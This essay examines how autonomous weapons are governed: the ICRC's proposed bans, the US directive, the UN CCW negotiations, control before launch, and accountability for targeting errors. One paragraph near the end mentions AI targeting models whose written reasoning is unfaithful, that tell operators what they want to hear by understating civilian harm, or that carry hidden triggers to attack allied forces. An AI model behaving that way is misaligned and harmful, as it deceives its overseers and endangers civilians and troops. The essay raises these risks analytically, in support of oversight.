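The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that armies will use some autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose use carries an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its operator can't foresee the outcome of using force with it, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). States would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale.

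The argument for a ban is that a commander who doesn't know which conditions make a drone fail can't choose a safe place to send it. Putting the ban into practice is harder. Suppose drone A mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks in all weather. Drone B mistakes 0.1 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in snow, but nobody has tested it in snow. If 2 per cent of the vehicles it sees are in snow, B's overall error rate is

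(0.98 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 20) ≈ 0.5 per cent

A ban on unpredictable weapons would remove B and keep A, which makes twice as many mistakes. Supporters of the ban could answer that nearly all of B's mistakes would come on the first snowy days, and that a ban would push the army to test B in snow and then ground it in bad weather. That works only for conditions that testers think to test. This half of the proposal therefore depends on whether testers can in fact recognise an unpredictable weapon before it fails.

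The other half has a moral basis that would hold even if the machine never chose the wrong person. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

The ICRC (2026) also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and launchers. This excludes houses and bridges, which become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. The practical argument for the restriction is that a tank is a military object whoever is nearby, but a person can stop being a lawful target in a second, by surrendering or being wounded. The restriction would forbid the drones that reportedly attacked whatever they found near Bakhmut. It wouldn't protect the driver of the pipe truck, because the software identifies his truck as a launcher.

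Opponents doubt that a ban would hold. The ICRC cites as a precedent the protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. But a blinding laser is a separate device with a narrow use, while autonomy may be a setting in a drone that looks the same whether the setting is on or off. The ICRC also cites the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the mine treaty since 2025.

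### "Appropriate" judgement

The United States opposes a ban and relies on Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the Patriot cases give the Pentagon a good argument for this flexibility. A rule that merely required someone's approval would endanger a crew facing a salvo of missiles, who may not have time to approve each interceptor. It also would not have saved the British Tornado, because the crew that shot it down approved the launch.

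The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires much of the judgement to be made before a weapon is used. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it should stop or ask an operator for further input. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) notes that the update left the core of the 2012 policy unchanged.

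Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks by missiles and other objects. Patriot's automatic mode is exempt, although its errors are among the best documented. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Critics reply that the US Defense Department writes its own standard for autonomous weapons, applies it and seldom publishes the result, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons the reviewers have rejected or sent back for changes. The American position depends on whether this internal review stops dangerous weapons, and there is hardly any public evidence either way.

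The rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and called for annual reviews. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

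The deadline passed in early September. The government had still not published a new version at the end of that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese news agency report summarising a Washington Post article. The Pentagon's plans have moved faster than its published rules. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance for setting up a new command that Hegseth proposed in early October.

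The United States has also promoted a voluntary standard, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Few other international texts address the reviewer's own errors. But the declaration doesn't define how much training is enough. A state could satisfy it with a one-hour lecture, whereas the plant experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that people need to see the aid fail.

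### Control before launch

A 2026 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that the control people exercise before launching an autonomous weapon can be enough. They choose the area, the time, the kind of target and the weapon, and they can decline to launch if they don't know enough. Artillery is similar, since few people would say that a gunner has no control over a shell just because nobody can call it back.

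Turkey took a position close to this at the UN talks in September. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that references to control shouldn't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey would accept autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised beforehand.

The comparison with artillery works best when the flight is short. Suppose a commander has checked that a road is empty of civilians, and that civilian vehicles arrive at random, on average once every *T* hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours of the check is

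1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

On a quiet road with one vehicle every five hours, the chance is about 2 per cent for a six-minute flight and 33 per cent for a two-hour search. On a busier road with one vehicle every ten minutes, it is 45 per cent after six minutes. A commander could reasonably rely on the check for the six-minute flight over the quiet road, but not in the other two cases.

A shell goes where the gunner aims it, but a searching drone chooses its own target, which adds uncertainty. If the drone's classifier is very good, a tractor the commander didn't expect may drive past safely. Control before launch is therefore sufficient only if the commander's information stays true until the strike, or if the weapon handles changes well. Militaries can measure both in exercises, but an attack in a city, such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, would be unlikely to meet either condition.

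### Machines compared with frightened soldiers

Soldiers can shoot the wrong people because they are tired, frightened or angry, and machines don't have these states. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot could hold its fire until it was sure of its target, since it doesn't need to protect its own life. The *Vincennes* case gives this argument some support, because the ship's crew misread correct data under pressure.

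Russia's delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons for reducing harm and no convincing reason for new restrictions, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control.

The ICRC answers that promoters of new weapons often call them more humane, yet the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a fair reason to be wary of such claims, but it doesn't show what effect autonomy had, because commanders in those wars also chose how many civilian deaths to accept and how many targets to attack.

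A better objection is that armies may not buy the kind of robot Arkin describes, which can wait before firing. A cheap attack drone has a battery that lasts minutes, and it will be destroyed anyway. Its designers have a reason to make it hit something before the battery runs out, which could create a deadline much like a soldier's. The only good way to find out whether machines err less than people would be to give both the same targets under the same conditions, and the test would have to be repeated for every weapon and place.

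Supporters of autonomy also argue that an army that refuses it will lose to one that doesn't. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) identifies this fear as an obstacle to international rules. A simple game shows when the fear is justified. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one army, with 4 as the best.

| This army's choice | Opponent keeps limits | Opponent drops limits |
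|---|---|---|
| Keep limits | 3 | 1 |
| Drop limits | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, this army does better by dropping its limits. The opponent reasons the same way, so both drop their limits and get 2 each, although they would prefer the 3 each would get if both kept them.

Suppose that unrestricted weapons also hit friendly troops and start unwanted fights, so that an army that drops its limits while the other keeps them gets only 2.5. Each army then prefers to keep its limits as long as the other does. An agreement could hold, but only if each army could tell whether the other was cheating. Inspectors would struggle to check a software setting. Even after an attack, investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drones' code only because the makers hadn't encrypted it.

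So the argument from competition depends on how much military advantage autonomy provides after accounting for its errors, and on which uses provide it. Defence against missiles and steering under jamming probably account for much of the advantage, and the ICRC's proposal would leave room for both. Even so, governments seem increasingly wary of making commitments on military AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries backed a voluntary plan for military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the agreement at the next summit.

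### The systems that weapons rules leave out

None of these proposals would have applied to the list that included the school in Minab. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover decision-support systems, and the UN talks are about weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Yet much of the reported harm from targeting errors, including harm described in the disputed accounts from Gaza, involves lists and recommendations that people approved. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to align their talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI.

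Strict rules for weapons alone could widen the gap. An army could avoid them by having a person click "approve" on every target. The weapon would then no longer count as autonomous, although the person might add almost nothing.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to name a person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement, conduct legal reviews of the software, and have operators review each target carefully at every stage. They also want records of the model's reasoning that people can read and audit.

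A large command could staff the careful reviews if it had trained enough analysts. With four 12-minute stages per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take 800 hours of work, or 80 people working ten hours each.

The reasoning records are a less certain remedy. A language model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, which is why Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for "faithful" records. They also warn that a model may give its operators the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but targets allied forces when a certain trigger appears. Research suggests that a red team can miss such hidden behaviour.

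Opponents of extending the rules can reply that software which recommends targets doesn't attack anyone, and that the law already binds the officers who use it. They can also argue that a broad rule might slow down harmless tools, such as a map that marks hospitals. Their case depends on reviewers rejecting most of the wrong targets. If reviewers reject hardly any, decision-support systems differ little in practice from autonomous weapons. A headquarters could measure this by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject.

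### What the UN experts agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to draft possible elements of an agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

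The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirm that humanitarian law applies to it. They require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law. They call for measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and for people to understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances. The elements are not binding, and Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations.

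Before the group adopted the description, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that what matters is whether a weapon "is capable of" acting in this way, not its purpose or main function. A drone that can choose its own targets would count even if its maker advertised it as supervised. The Pentagon's approach looks instead at the operator's role. Consistent with that approach, though, the chair also said that an operator may pick out a particular formation, but that a weapon which searches for a whole class of objects is choosing targets for itself.

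The group weakened the text in the final hours of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with one to ethics. It also dropped a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary of The Washington Post's report. 谭 adds that the US and Russian teams each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and that small delegations couldn't keep up with the edits.

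In den Bosch still called the result "monumental", while Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations. The loss of "traceability" may matter most for hidden errors, since investigators need a record of what the machine did. The text still calls for understanding a weapon's likely effects. That keeps part of the idea of predictability, but a government can more easily claim to have done it.

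The central phrase is also vague. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, prefer "meaningful human control". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably lacked such control, even though they approved the launch. Opponents object that nobody has said how much understanding or time is enough, and that a new standard could forbid weapons that are lawful today. Both objections are reasonable. States could address them by putting measurable requirements in a treaty, such as a minimum time for review or a maximum search area, but they haven't agreed on any.

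### The Geneva conference

Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution in favour of international controls. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed 30 days of treaty negotiations over the next two years. CCW members were to decide on the proposal at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

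The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday the 21st without launching treaty negotiations. Members instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which said existing law was enough. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

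Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night of the talks, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3.30. Løvold supports a treaty and thinks states will now have to pursue one elsewhere. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

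Supporters have another route. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the members, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference, and no single state can block it. By September, 70 members had expressed support for negotiations. They could probably write a treaty this way, but they couldn't make Russia or the United States join it.

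### A supplier's limits and two presidents' promises

Anthropic, the U.S. company that makes the language model in Maven, has also tried to set limits. It sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't rule out such weapons in the future. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do.

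The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

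The developer probably knows more about how its model fails, while the military answers to elected officials and knows more about how it will use the model, so each lacks some of the information needed to judge the risk. June's presidential memorandum favours the military on one point. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

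Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both countries keep the promise, an officer with only 20 seconds to review the AI's output could count as "involved", just as a careful analyst would.

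### Who answers for an error nobody foresaw

When a machine makes an unexpected error, it may be hard to blame anyone fairly. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that the programmers may have warned that the weapon could be wrong, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The law leaves a similar gap. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, so a commander who reasonably relied on a well-tested weapon would usually not be guilty of one. A state is responsible for its forces' unlawful acts, but an honest and reasonable mistake may not be unlawful. The pipe truck driver's family could then find that nobody had broken the law or owed them anything.

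People often call an error unforeseeable when they could have foreseen it in general. Suppose a commander sends out 200 drones, and each has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake. Nobody can know which drones will do so, but the expected number is four, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98 per cent

The officer who approves those flights has in effect accepted about four wrong strikes, and can be held responsible for that decision as for any other that knowingly puts civilians at risk.

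A few errors are of a kind that nobody could foresee. Perhaps nobody could have expected radar interference to create the false missile that led to the loss of the F-18. But after the first report, such a fault is foreseeable, and responsibility moves to whoever keeps using the weapon without a fix. Otherwise, an army that doesn't collect reports of near misses could plead ignorance for years.

The UN experts' draft recognised that states can't transfer responsibility to machines, a point that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. Naming an accountable person for each engagement, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest, would put this into practice. But the army might name whoever used the system last. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The analyst with ninety seconds didn't choose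 the training data, the threshold or the deadline. The officials who did should answer for those choices, and she should answer for ignoring evidence she had time to see.

Compensation doesn't have to depend on finding someone at fault. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly proposed making states liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons, even if no person had committed a crime. States at war would resist paying, and the driver's family would still have to prove that the truck was carrying pipes, against army records that listed it as a destroyed launcher.
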